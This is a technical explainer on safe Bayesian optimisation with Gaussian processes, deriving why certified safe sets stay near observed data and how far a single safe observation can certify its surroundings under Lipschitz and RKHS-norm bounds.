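# Why safe exploration stays near observed data, and how far a safe region can expand

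## Learning when every trial must be safe

Safe exploration means learning about an unknown system by running trials on it when some possible trials would do damage. The problem arises when the only way to find out what a setting does is to try it, as in tuning robots and engines or choosing medical treatments. One large family of methods runs a trial only if a statistical model, fitted to the trials so far, gives high confidence that the outcome will be safe. That confidence generally falls with distance from past trials, so these methods work outwards from a starting point already trusted to be safe. If a dangerous region separates two safe ones, such a method can thoroughly explore the one where it starts and never find the other.

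### A drone with two gains

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the controller of a small quadrotor drone. The controller had two adjustable numbers, or gains. One sets how strongly the drone moves toward its target position, and the other damps its speed. In every trial the drone made the same one-metre change of position, and the researchers scored it over five seconds of flight. They let each gain range from −0.6 to 0.1, deliberately including positive values, which certainly crash the drone. Because the on-board software was proprietary, they had no accurate model of the system and could not compute beforehand which pairs of gains were good or bad. They did know one pair, (−0.4, −0.4), that made the drone fly badly but stably. The scores were noisy, mostly because the drone never started from exactly the same position twice.

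An input x, here a pair of gains, is safe when q(x) ≥ T, where the *safety function* q gives each input a number and T is the *threshold*. In the drone experiment, q was flight performance, and T ruled out anything significantly worse than the starting pair. Often safety and performance are different quantities, so there are at least two unknown functions to learn. For example, a controller with high gains can track its target closely on average but still overshoot and break a limit on the control inputs. One safety function is enough to explain the method.

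The *true safe region* is the set of all inputs where q(x) ≥ T, including any not yet found. It may have several separate parts. For example, in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) plot a one-dimensional toy function, q(x) = sin(10x³ − 5x − 10) + x²/3 − 1/2 with T = 0, over a range where it rises above the threshold on two stretches. The unsafe stretch between them is a *gap*.

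The inputs that people know to be safe before learning starts form the *safe seed*. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) point out in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* that without a seed, the learner has no input it can safely try first. But the seed only justifies the first trial. To move to an untested input, the learner must assume something that ties the value of q there to its values at tested inputs. If q could take any value between two measurements, no number of safe trials would show that an untested input is safe.

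### Gaussian processes

That assumption usually comes from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A Gaussian process is defined by a mean function, which most authors set to zero after rescaling the data, and a *kernel* k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. The distribution before any data arrive is called the *prior*. It describes which functions seem plausible, and in particular how wiggly they are.

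A common kernel is the squared exponential,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²).

Here s² is the prior variance, which sets how large the function's values tend to be, and ℓ is the *lengthscale*, the distance over which values stay correlated. The correlation between the values at two points is 0.61 when the points are one lengthscale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead used a kernel from the Matérn family, which allows rougher functions. They chose a lengthscale of 0.05 for both gains because they believed a change of 0.05 to 0.1 makes a very different controller. Each gain's range was therefore 14 lengthscales wide.

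Now suppose there have been N trials, at inputs x₁, …, x_N, with measured safety values z₁, …, z_N. Each measurement is the true value plus normally distributed noise. Conditioning the prior on these data gives the *posterior*, which is again a Gaussian process, with this mean and variance at any input x:

μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ z

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ kₓ

The vector z contains the N measurements, and kₓ contains the covariances between x and each tested input. kₓᵀ is the same vector written as a row. K is the N × N matrix of covariances among the tested inputs, σₙ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. So μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements. A measurement gets more weight if its input correlates strongly with x, and the inverse matrix corrects for noise and redundant measurements. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x), and the second term subtracts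 the part explained by the data.

The formula for σ²(x) does not include the measurements z. With the kernel and noise level fixed, the uncertainty at x therefore depends only on where the trials took place, not on their results. Ten excellent results in one corner reduce the uncertainty elsewhere exactly as much as ten mediocre results at the same points would.

### The certified safe set

The *certified safe set* is the set of inputs that the model currently declares safe:

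{x : μ(x) − β^{1/2} σ(x) ≥ T}.

The *confidence multiplier* β^{1/2} is the number of standard deviations by which the predicted mean must exceed the threshold T. Under the posterior, q(x) is normal with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). If T lies exactly β^{1/2} standard deviations below the mean, the chance that q(x) falls below T is 1 − Φ(β^{1/2}), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This chance is about 16% for a multiplier of 1, 2.3% for 2, and 0.1% for 3. With two independent safety functions and a multiplier of 2, an input that is borderline for both has about a 4.5% chance of violating at least one.

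For example, suppose the kernel is squared exponential with prior variance 1, the noise variance is 0.01, T = 0, and the only trial so far returned z = 1. The matrices are then single numbers, so the formulas simplify to μ = k/1.01 and σ² = 1 − k²/1.01, where k is the covariance between x and the tested input.

| Distance from the trial | k | μ | σ | μ − 2σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
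| 0.3 lengthscales | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 1 lengthscale | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 |
| 3 lengthscales | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 |

The first two rows are in the certified set and the last two are not. One lengthscale from the trial, the predicted value is still well above the threshold, and the point is excluded only because the uncertainty is too large. By three lengthscales, the prediction is back to the prior, and the trial has practically no effect on it. An input can therefore be safe but fall outside the certified set because there is too little evidence about it.

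### The loop

Learning then proceeds in rounds.

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all trials so far, and compute μ and σ at every candidate input. The candidates usually form a finite grid or pool. The expensive part is inverting the N × N matrix, at a cost that grows as N³.
2. Certify: keep only the candidates whose lower bound μ − β^{1/2}σ clears T.
3. Choose the next input from the certified set, using a scoring rule known as an *acquisition function*.
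4. Run the trial and record the noisy result.
5. Add the result to the data and go back to step 1.

Trials near the edge of the certified set tend to reduce the uncertainty just beyond it. If the results are good, some inputs just outside the set clear the threshold in the next round, and the set grows. The set can also shrink, since a disappointing measurement lowers μ nearby. Sui and colleagues prevent this in their version by intersecting each round's confidence intervals with all the earlier ones, so a certified input stays certified.

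Practitioners differ on whether to re-estimate the kernel's lengthscale and variance in step 1 as well. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed both values before the first flight. They worried that a kernel estimated from data the algorithm had selected could produce intervals that miss the true function, and here the intervals are the only protection against a crash.

With a multiplier of 2, their first few flights used gains close to the starting pair. The next flights used gains farther away to enlarge the certified set, and later ones used small variations on the best gains. After 30 flights the drone responded quickly and smoothly, and none of the flights had fallen below the threshold.

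That clean record is limited evidence of safety. As Berkenkamp and colleagues note, a constant multiplier roughly bounds the risk per trial, not the risk over the whole run, so the 2.3% applies to each flight separately. Even if all 30 flights had been at the allowed limit, we would expect only 0.7 unsafe flights. If their outcomes were also independent, the chance of at least one unsafe flight would have been about 50%. Most flights were presumably well inside the limit, so the real risk was probably much lower, but 30 flights can't establish that.

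### Learning the function or finding its best value

Two papers from 2015 established the field. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues sought to model machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines accurately without taking any unsafe measurements. Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for finding the best safe setting, such as the pattern of electrical stimulation that most helps a patient with a spinal cord injury.

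The first task is *safe active learning*, and the second is *safe Bayesian optimisation*. They differ in step 3 of the loop. In active learning, a standard acquisition function is the entropy of the prediction, ½ log(2πe σ²(x)), where σ is the model's uncertainty about the quantity to be learned. The entropy rises with σ, so this rule picks the input where the model's uncertainty is highest. In optimisation, exploring everything would waste trials on regions that are safe but clearly mediocre. SafeOpt therefore considers a certified input only if it could still turn out to be the best, or if it could enlarge the certified set should its value be at the top of its confidence interval. It picks the most uncertain of these inputs.

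Step 2 is the same for both. Li and colleagues use this when they analyse how far from its data such a method can explore. Their argument concerns only the certified set, so it holds for any acquisition function.

An experiment on film ratings by Sui and colleagues shows how step 2 affects behaviour. They counted a film as "unsafe" if the user rated it below the average of all ratings. For one user, SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi* and recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser with no certified set ranged more widely, and by its fourth pick had reached *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. The pattern was similar over the whole test. The ordinary optimiser picked an unsafe film considerably sooner than SafeOpt did, and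 it also covered practically all of the films that a safe method could have reached.

### Two measures of smoothness

The 2.3% figure is correct if q is a typical draw from the chosen Gaussian process prior. Guarantees for a fixed, unknown q need an explicit limit on how irregular q can be, and two such limits are common in this literature.

The *Lipschitz constant* L caps how fast a function can change per unit of distance: |q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of inputs, where d is the distance between them. For example, sin(3x) has L = 3 because its slope stays between −3 and 3. If it equals 0.6 at some point, it can't drop below zero within a distance of 0.2. To certify a new input, the original form of SafeOpt takes the lower confidence bound at an already certified input, subtracts L times the distance between the two inputs, and checks whether the result is at least T. Sui and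 colleagues also offer a variant that certifies inputs by the confidence bounds alone, which Berkenkamp and colleagues used on the drone.

The second limit, the *RKHS norm bound* B, is more abstract. Every kernel has its own space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), whose members are sums of kernel-shaped bumps, or limits of such sums. A function with bumps of height αᵢ centred at xᵢ has the squared norm Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). B is an upper bound on the norm, which is large for functions that reach large values or vary sharply compared with the width of a bump.

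Under the squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1, two inputs with a covariance of 0.9 are a little under half a lengthscale apart. The smallest-norm function that equals 1 at both inputs is the sum of two bumps of height 0.53, one centered at each input, and its norm is about 1.03. To equal 1 at the first input and −1 at the second, the bumps need heights of 10 and −10 because they nearly cancel, and the norm is √20, about 4.5. Both functions have magnitude 1 at these inputs, but the second has a larger norm because it changes sign over a distance where function values usually change very little under this kernel.

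Berkenkamp and colleagues give a value of the multiplier β^{1/2} that makes the confidence intervals hold for all inputs and all trials together, with a probability the user picks. This value equals B plus a term that depends on the noise and grows with the number of trials. For the function that swings from 1 to −1, the guarantee therefore requires a multiplier above 4.5, more than twice the value used to fly the drone.

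Both L and B are assumed rather than learned from the data. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) explains that a loose B makes the method overly cautious, while one that is too low can allow unsafe trials. L is easier to determine. According to Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, engineers can sometimes derive it from physics or a good simulator. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a bound on the RKHS norm, such as B, from ordinary engineering knowledge.

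## Why safety confidence fades with distance from the data

The drone's safety check used neither L nor B, so only the kernel connected an untested pair of gains to the flights so far. The kernel also keeps this kind of exploration local.

Both posterior formulas depend on the trials through the covariance vector kₓ. Under a kernel like the squared exponential, every entry of kₓ shrinks towards zero as x moves away from the data. The mean μ(x) therefore returns to the prior mean of zero, however good the measurements were. The term subtracted from the prior variance s² also shrinks to zero, so σ²(x) rises back to s². As a result, the lower bound μ − β^{1/2}σ tends to −β^{1/2}s. With β^{1/2} = 2 and s = 1, this limit is −2, far below a threshold of zero.

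As in the earlier example with one trial, the uncertainty returns sooner than the mean fades. If the trial is almost noise-free, the standard deviation at an input with correlation ρ to the tested one is about s√(1 − ρ²), where s is the prior standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.9, it is already 44% of s.

With T = 0, the model gives an input far from all data a 50% chance of being safe, so it does not classify distant inputs as dangerous. It also implies that there are further safe regions. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) shows that a one-dimensional function with a squared exponential kernel rises through zero on average once every 2πℓ, or about 6.3 lengthscales. By symmetry, such a function spends half its length below zero, so an unsafe stretch averages about 3.1 lengthscales. But the model has no information about where the next safe region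 starts, and a 50% chance is far below the 97.7% required with a multiplier of 2.

Most theory on the posterior variance is about how small it becomes near data. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, derive an upper bound on the variance at a point from the number of trials within an "information radius" of it. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) adds that extra trials never increase the variance, so such a bound can ignore trials too far away to help. To show that exploration stays local, we instead need a lower bound on the variance, which limits confidence far from data.

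Other models can also be designed to behave like Gaussian processes in this respect. Ordinary neural networks have nothing built in that makes them uncertain away from their training data, so *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) uses networks whose predicted variance moves towards a preset value as the input gets farther from a set of representative data points.

### The local-exploration theorem

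Li and colleagues prove a theorem that puts a number on the distance. It has three premises.

- The safety function q is a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero. The largest value of its kernel is the prior variance s², which is at most 1.
- The kernel has *correlation weakened by distance*: for every δ > 0 there is a distance r such that k(x, x′) ≤ δ whenever x and x′ are at least r apart.
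- There are N measurements with normally distributed noise of variance σₙ², and their squares average at most 1. In symbols, ‖z‖ ≤ √N.

The cap on the measurements is a mild condition because analysts usually rescale their data to mean 0 and variance 1, which gives ‖z‖ = √N exactly.

Now take any δ between 0 and sσₙ/√N, and the distance r that belongs to it. If x is at least r away from every tested input, then

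P(q(x) ≥ T | data) ≤ Φ( (Nδ/σₙ² − T) / √(s² − Nδ²/σₙ²) ).

In practice, one uses the theorem to find r from the required probability, Φ(β^{1/2}), where β^{1/2} is the multiplier. Setting the fraction inside Φ equal to β^{1/2} and solving gives δ, and the kernel formula converts δ into r. No input farther than r from every data point can enter the certified safe set. With several safety functions, an input must pass the check for each one, so the smallest radius applies.

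### The proof

The argument takes the two posterior formulas and asks how much the data could possibly contribute at a distant point.

1. **The covariances are small.** Each of the N entries of kₓ is between 0 and δ, so ‖kₓ‖ ≤ √N δ.
2. **The inverse matrix can't magnify much.** K is a covariance matrix, so none of its eigenvalues is negative. Adding σₙ²I raises every eigenvalue by σₙ², so those of K + σₙ²I are at least σₙ², and those of the inverse are at most 1/σₙ². Multiplying a vector by the inverse therefore makes it at most 1/σₙ² times as long.
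3. **The mean is close to zero.** The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the product of two vectors to the product of their lengths. Hence |μ(x)| ≤ ‖kₓ‖ · ‖(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹z‖ ≤ √N δ · √N/σₙ² = Nδ/σₙ².
4. **The variance is close to its prior value.** The data subtract kₓᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹kₓ, which is at most ‖kₓ‖²/σₙ² ≤ Nδ²/σₙ². So σ²(x) ≥ s² − Nδ²/σₙ². The ceiling on δ keeps this number positive.
5. **Combine them.** Under the posterior, P(q(x) ≥ T) = Φ((μ(x) − T)/σ(x)). Putting in the largest possible mean and the smallest possible standard deviation gives the bound.

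The proof has two harmless gaps. Step 1 requires that covariances not be strongly negative, but the definition only limits how large they can be. The usual kernels are positive everywhere, so they satisfy both conditions. Step 5 requires a nonnegative numerator, because dividing a negative number by a smaller standard deviation lowers the result. The formula can therefore understate the probability if T is greater than Nδ/σₙ², but the predicted mean is then below the threshold, so the point could not be certified as safe with any positive multiplier.

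The theorem concerns the true value q(x), but some systems respond to the noisy reading, for example when a sensor value triggers an emergency stop. Li and colleagues point out that the certified set must then use the larger standard deviation √(σ²(x) + σₙ²). This only makes the set smaller, so r is still a valid limit.

### When the theorem gives a radius

For some thresholds and multipliers, no δ is small enough. As δ goes to zero, the bound goes to Φ(−T/s), the prior probability of safety. A usable δ exists if that probability is below the required Φ(β^{1/2}). Li and colleagues state this condition as a corollary: any positive multiplier works if T ≥ 0, but if T < 0 the multiplier must be greater than |T|/s.

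The exception is a threshold so low that the prior alone is enough to certify an input. With T = −2.5, s = 1 and a multiplier of 2, the prior probability of safety is Φ(2.5), or 99.4%, which exceeds the required 97.7%. Every input therefore starts out certified, so the learner could make its first trial anywhere. Only a bad measurement nearby can remove an input's certification. Li and colleagues set this case aside because a safety condition that nearly every input meets by default is of little interest for safe learning.

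The radius grows quickly as the threshold T approaches the exception. In the example below, the radius is 0.56 at T = 0, 0.61 at T = −1, and 0.76 at T = −1.9. At T = −2, there is no finite radius.

### A gap that ten trials can't cross

Li and colleagues apply the theorem to their toy function, which has two safe regions. All ten trials are in the left-hand one. With a noise variance of 0.01, a prior variance of 1 and T = 0, the bound simplifies to Φ(1000δ/√(1 − 1000δ²)). The multiplier is 2, and setting the fraction equal to 2 gives δ ≈ 0.002, well under the ceiling of 0.0316.

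They fitted a Matérn-5/2 kernel, which for two inputs a distance d apart is

k = (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 d/ℓ).

The fitted lengthscale was about 0.1256. This kernel stays below 0.002 beyond 4.485 lengthscales, which is a distance of r = 4.485 × 0.1256 ≈ 0.563. Li and colleagues put the distance between the two safe regions at more than 0.7, which is farther than r.

The conclusion holds wherever the trials are in the left-hand region. Solving q(x) = 0 shows that the unsafe stretch runs from about −0.68 to −0.01, so even a trial at the edge of that region would be about 0.67 from the nearest safe input on the other side. The covariance at that distance is about 0.0004, and by the theorem the probability of safety there is at most 65%. The true value of q just beyond the unsafe stretch is above the threshold, but ten trials in the left-hand region can't establish that under this model.

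### How the radius depends on the kernel

For every kernel in the table, r is proportional to the lengthscale, so doubling the fitted lengthscale would have raised r to 1.13, and the theorem would not have excluded the second region. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), which applies a Gaussian process safety check to exploration in stochastic environments, relies on this connection. With a well-chosen lengthscale, its safe set grows around new samples much as it would under a rule based on a Lipschitz constant and distance.

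The shape of the kernel matters too. The Matérn kernels have a roughness setting ν, and the squared exponential is their limit as ν goes to infinity. At ν = 1/2 the functions are continuous but too jagged to have a slope, while at ν = 5/2 they have two derivatives. The table gives distances in lengthscales for s = 1. The first three columns of numbers come from Li and colleagues, and the 0.002 column gives the radius for their example with ten trials. The last two columns, which are not in their paper, come from solving the same equation with N = 100 and N = 1,000.

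| Kernel | k ≤ 0.3 | k ≤ 0.1 | k ≤ 0.002 (N = 10) | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared exponential | 1.55 | 2.15 | 3.53 | 4.13 | 4.65 |
| Matérn-5/2 | 1.46 | 2.21 | 4.49 | 5.69 | 6.88 |
| Matérn-3/2 | 1.41 | 2.25 | 4.89 | 6.35 | 7.79 |
| Matérn-1/2 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 6.22 | 8.52 | 10.82 |

The order of the kernels reverses from left to right. Matérn-1/2, the roughest, is the first to fall to 0.3 and the last to fall to 0.002. If Li and colleagues had used it with the same lengthscale, r would have been 0.78, and the theorem would have allowed a jump across the gap. But a learner with that kernel would be less likely to make the jump, because certification needs high correlations. At 0.3 lengthscales, the Matérn-1/2 correlation is already down to 0.74, compared with 0.96 for the squared exponential. So a kernel with a larger r does not necessarily let the learner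 certify more.

It is also hard to tell from data which row of the table applies. Rasmussen and Williams doubt that a finite set of noisy measurements can distinguish Matérn kernels with ν of 7/2 or more from one another, or from the squared exponential. They also report that the statistician Michael Stein considers the squared exponential unrealistically smooth for many physical processes and recommends the Matérn family. The value of r for ten trials differs by almost a whole lengthscale between ν = 5/2 and the squared exponential. In *The Kernel Cookbook*, Duvenaud writes that the kernel determines almost all of how a Gaussian process generalises, and he gives this as the reason two well-known software packages deliberately offer no default kernel.

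### More trials enlarge the radius

The theorem limits the jump from a *given* set of trials. It contains N, and r grows with N. When T = 0 and s = 1, the solution for δ is very close to β^{1/2}σₙ²/N, so ten times as many trials make δ ten times smaller. For the squared exponential kernel this gives

r ≈ ℓ √(2 ln(N / (β^{1/2}σₙ²))).

In the toy example, with the lengthscale fixed at 0.1256, r rises slowly, from 0.56 at ten trials to about 0.72 at 100 and 0.86 at 1,000. It passes the 0.67 width of the gap after a little over 50 trials. (The values for more than ten trials come from putting a larger N into the formula; the paper does not report them.) Once r exceeds the gap's width, the theorem alone no longer excludes the second region. Li and colleagues write that conventional safe learning never explores that region, but a calculation for N = 10 cannot show this.

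They may well be right about what happens in practice, because the bound is very loose. In their illustration, further trials in the left-hand region left the certified set almost unchanged. They describe the bound as a worst case under mild assumptions and note that real models explore less.

The bound is loose mainly because the second step of the proof assumes that the inverse matrix magnifies the measurements by the full factor of 1/σₙ². Suppose that all ten trials used the same input and returned 1, and that the covariance with a distant x is 0.002. The bound on the predicted mean is then Nδ/σₙ² = 2, but the actual mean is Nδ/(N + σₙ²), or about 0.002. Even a million repetitions of the trial would not raise it above 0.002. The magnification approaches the full factor only when neighbouring trials return sharply different values, which rarely happens when the function is smooth and the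 noise is low.

Noise has a similarly misleading effect on r. Since δ is roughly proportional to σₙ²/N, a sensor with a hundredth of the noise variance enlarges r as much as a hundred times more trials would. In the toy example, r would again be about 0.86, with only ten trials. But the measurements were already accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on values around 1, so making them more accurate adds little information about a point five lengthscales away.

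Even with few trials, the theorem does not rule out crossing a gap of ordinary size. Under a squared exponential prior with T = 0, the average unsafe stretch is 3.1 lengthscales, which is less than the 3.5 that the bound allows after ten trials. For Matérn-5/2, the average is 2.4 and the bound is 4.5. The gap in the toy example is unusually wide, at 5.4 lengthscales. When a learner fails to cross an average gap, the reason is that the posterior uncertainty returns rapidly away from the data, and one has to compute that posterior case by case. The theorem also cannot show what an unlimited number of trials could reveal, because its bound becomes useless as N goes to infinity.

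### Kernels that don't fade

Every premise of the theorem is needed, because dropping one can let the learner jump any distance. For example, Li and colleagues mention that the cosine kernel, k(x, x′) = cos(|x − x′|) in one dimension, lacks the fading property. Its correlation returns to 1 every 2π. If a trial at x = 0 gives a value of 1, with noise variance 0.01, the lower bound at x = 0 is 0.79. The bound is the same at every multiple of 2π, although the model predicts an unsafe trough between each multiple and the next.

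By Bochner's theorem, which Rasmussen and Williams quote, every continuous stationary kernel (one that depends only on x − x′) is a mixture of waves with non-negative weights. The squared exponential and Matérn kernels spread their weight over a continuous range of frequencies. Their waves are in step at distance zero but drift out of step farther away and cancel, so the kernel falls toward zero. The cosine kernel has only one frequency, so it oscillates without fading.

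With this kernel, the learner can cross gaps because it assumes that q is a pure wave of known period. If q is not such a wave, the certificates don't guarantee safety. If the assumed period is wrong by 5%, the prediction is off by half a period after ten periods, so the learner can mistake the bottom of a trough for a peak and certify it as safe.

Adding a constant c to a fading kernel also breaks the premise, since the covariance then never falls below c. The constant represents an unknown overall level that all inputs share. Suppose the level has variance 4, the local variation around it has variance 1, and the first trial returns 5. Far away, the predicted mean is 3.99 and the standard deviation is 1.34, so the lower bound is 1.30, and that one reading certifies every input at any distance. Before the trial the lower bound was about −4.5, so the certification depends on the data and not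 on the prior alone. Under the fitted model, q is high in general and varies little around its level, so the certification would be wrong if q had a deep local dip.

### Prior means and soft thresholds

The zero prior mean is a convenience. Given a better guess m(x), perhaps from a simulator, we can subtract it from q and apply the theorem to the difference, with threshold T − m(x). An optimistic prior mean thus has the same effect as a lower threshold. Wherever m(x) is at least T + β^{1/2}s, the exception to the corollary applies and x is certified before any trial. With T = 0, s = 1 and a multiplier of 2, a simulator that predicts 3 on the far side of a gap is enough to certify inputs there. All the evidence for safety then comes from the simulator. A learner that transfers data from an earlier machine similarly depends on outside evidence.

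This can also happen by accident. scikit-learn's *Gaussian Processes*, the user guide of a widely used Python library, describes a setting that replaces the zero prior mean with the average of the training data. In safe learning, the first training data come from the safe seed, so they are all good. Suppose that five seed trials return 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and T = 0. Subtracting the average puts the threshold at −1. If the analyst also rescales the five values to variance 1, the threshold becomes −7.1, and under a model with prior variance 1, every input is then almost certain to be safe. This confidence is unjustified for distant inputs because it comes from treating five readings from a safe corner as typical of the whole space. It is safer to set the scale from engineering knowledge of how widely q varies, including how bad it can get.

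### Why a better acquisition function doesn't help

A more adventurous rule for choosing trials would not get across the gap. Any rule can pick only from the certified set, and the theorem holds for any N tested inputs, however they were chosen. Trial N + 1 is therefore always within r of an earlier trial, where r is the value for N trials.

Recent methods keep this structure even when they change how the confidence bounds work. Like SafeOpt, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) takes both its candidates for the best setting and its candidates for enlarging the certified set from within that set. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) replaces the usual Gaussian process intervals with its own uncertainty bounds, but its safety proof still depends on sampling only inside the set that those bounds certify,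 and its final recommended setting comes from that set too. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a version of SafeOpt that stops when it can identify no new safe points or no possible improvement. If such a method reaches a gap that its model can't bridge, it finishes normally and returns the best setting it found on the near side, with no sign that a better one might exist elsewhere.

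The acquisition function affects progress within a region. One that wastes trials may run out of them before it has covered even the region where it started. A good one can also bring the data up to the edge of a gap, which shortens the distance to the far side. But no acquisition function can select a point on the far side until the model certifies a point there as safe.

Some constrained optimisers don't use a certified set. They lower an input's acquisition score according to the probability that it violates the constraint, as Li and colleagues note, but they keep it as a candidate. Such an optimiser can cross a gap of any width if the possible gain is large enough. If T = 0 and there are no data near the input it chooses, the trial has an even chance of being unsafe.

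## How far one safe observation can vouch for its surroundings

The local-exploration theorem sets an upper limit on how far a learner can jump. How far it can actually move depends on which other inputs its observations prove safe. In the simplest case, the learner has run one noiseless trial at x′ and observed q(x′) = v, where v is above the threshold T.

One safe observation alone cannot prove that any surrounding point is safe, because the proof also needs the Lipschitz constant L or the RKHS norm bound B. We assume for now that both are known.

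The running example has T = 0, v = 0.5 and L = 2. The kernel-based certificates use a squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1 and lengthscale 0.5, and B = 1.

### The Lipschitz ball

The Lipschitz condition gives q(x) ≥ v − L · d(x, x′). The right-hand side is at least T as long as

d(x, x′) ≤ (v − T)/L.

In the example, the radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25. L and v alone cannot guarantee a larger one, because the function v − L · d(x, x′) equals v at x′, satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and falls below T immediately outside the ball.

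The condition covers the whole ball, so a Lipschitz step can't jump over an unsafe gap. Suppose some input u on the straight line from x′ to x is unsafe. The function can fall from v to below T only over a distance greater than (v − T)/L, so u is outside the ball. Since x is farther from x′ than u is, x is outside too. This is true however narrow the gap is.

With exact values v₁, …, v_N at x₁, …, x_N, the lower limit on q(x) is the largest of the numbers vᵢ − L · d(x, xᵢ). This limit is a function with Lipschitz constant L that passes through all the data, so no sharper limit exists. The certified set is therefore a union of balls. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) gives SafeOpt's certified set in the same form. Each ball is safe throughout and centred on an observed input, so however often the learner adds observations and expands the set, it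 stays in the connected parts of the true safe region that contain its seed.

The argument relies on ordinary distance, for which every point on the line between x′ and another input is closer to x′ than that input is. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that their theory also works with other distance measures, and a kernel defines one.

### The kernel distance

In an RKHS, the value q(x) equals the inner product of q with k(·, x), the kernel-shaped bump centred at x. (An inner product is the equivalent for functions of the dot product of two vectors.) The difference q(x) − q(x′) is therefore the inner product of q with the difference between two bumps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the norm of q times the norm of that difference. The second factor is the *kernel distance*,

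d_k(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)),

which gives

|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ B · d_k(x, x′).

Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, proves this inequality and describes it as folklore. So B acts as a Lipschitz constant with respect to the kernel distance d_k. (The cross terms in Fiedler's expansion of d_k should have minus signs, not plus signs.)

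With prior variance 1, the kernel distance is √(2(1 − k)), where k is short for k(x, x′). For T = 0, the input x is safe if B · d_k ≤ v, or

k ≥ 1 − v²/(2B²).

If v is half of B, the correlation must be at least 0.875. The squared exponential kernel stays above 0.875 out to 0.52 lengthscales, a distance of 0.26 in the example.

Under this kernel, d_k is never more than d/ℓ, so B/ℓ is a valid Lipschitz constant. In the example, B/ℓ = 1/0.5 = 2, which is the L we started with, so the kernel-based radius is close to the Lipschitz radius of 0.25. It is slightly larger because d_k grows more slowly than d/ℓ as the inputs move apart. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaces L times the distance with B · d_k in a SafeOpt-style algorithm, so the user doesn't have to supply L separately.

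### The tightest bound from one value

The kernel-distance bound still certifies a smaller region than it could, because it uses only the difference between two values. A function with norm B can drop by the full B · d_k only if it goes from +½B · d_k at x′ to −½B · d_k at x. If we know that q(x′) = v, we can usually rule out a drop that large.

Again with prior variance 1, we can find the lowest value q(x) can actually take by splitting q into the part that the observation fixes and the part that remains free.

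1. Write q = v · k(·, x′) + g. The first term already equals v at x′, so g is zero there. This makes g orthogonal to the bump at x′.
2. Squared norms of orthogonal parts add up, as in Pythagoras' theorem. The first part has squared norm v², so the norm of g is at most √(B² − v²).
3. At x, the first part equals v · k. The value of g there is its inner product with the bump at x. Only the component of that bump orthogonal to the bump at x′ contributes, and this component has norm √(1 − k²).
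4. By Cauchy–Schwarz, g(x) can't be lower than −√(B² − v²) · √(1 − k²). Some g attains this value.

Therefore

q(x) ≥ v · k − √(B² − v²) · √(1 − k²).

For T = 0 and v > 0, the right-hand side is nonnegative when v · k ≥ √(B² − v²) · √(1 − k²). Squaring both sides and cancelling v²k² leaves B²k² ≥ B² − v², or

k ≥ √(1 − v²/B²).

Under the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale ℓ, the certified radius is ℓ√(−ln(1 − v²/B²)). The radius is 0.54 lengthscales at v = 0.5B, which is 0.27 in the example, and 1.29 lengthscales at v = 0.9B.

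The bound can also be written in terms of angles. If v = B cos θ and k = cos φ, it becomes q(x) ≥ B cos(θ + φ), and x is safe if the two angles add up to at most 90°. An observation of 0.5B gives θ = 60°, so φ, the angle for the move to x, can be at most 30°. With an observation of 0.9B, θ is only about 26°, and φ can be as large as about 64°.

Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, prove the general version, in which q(x) is within P(x)√(B² − ‖s‖²) of s(x) for any number of exact observations. Here s is the smallest-norm function through the data, and P(x) is the noise-free posterior standard deviation of a Gaussian process with the same kernel. With one observation, s is v · k(·, x′) and P is √(1 − k²). Maddalena and colleagues call the result known but not widely disseminated. The more common textbook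 version has B in place of the square root, so it does not subtract the part of the squared norm that the data already account for.

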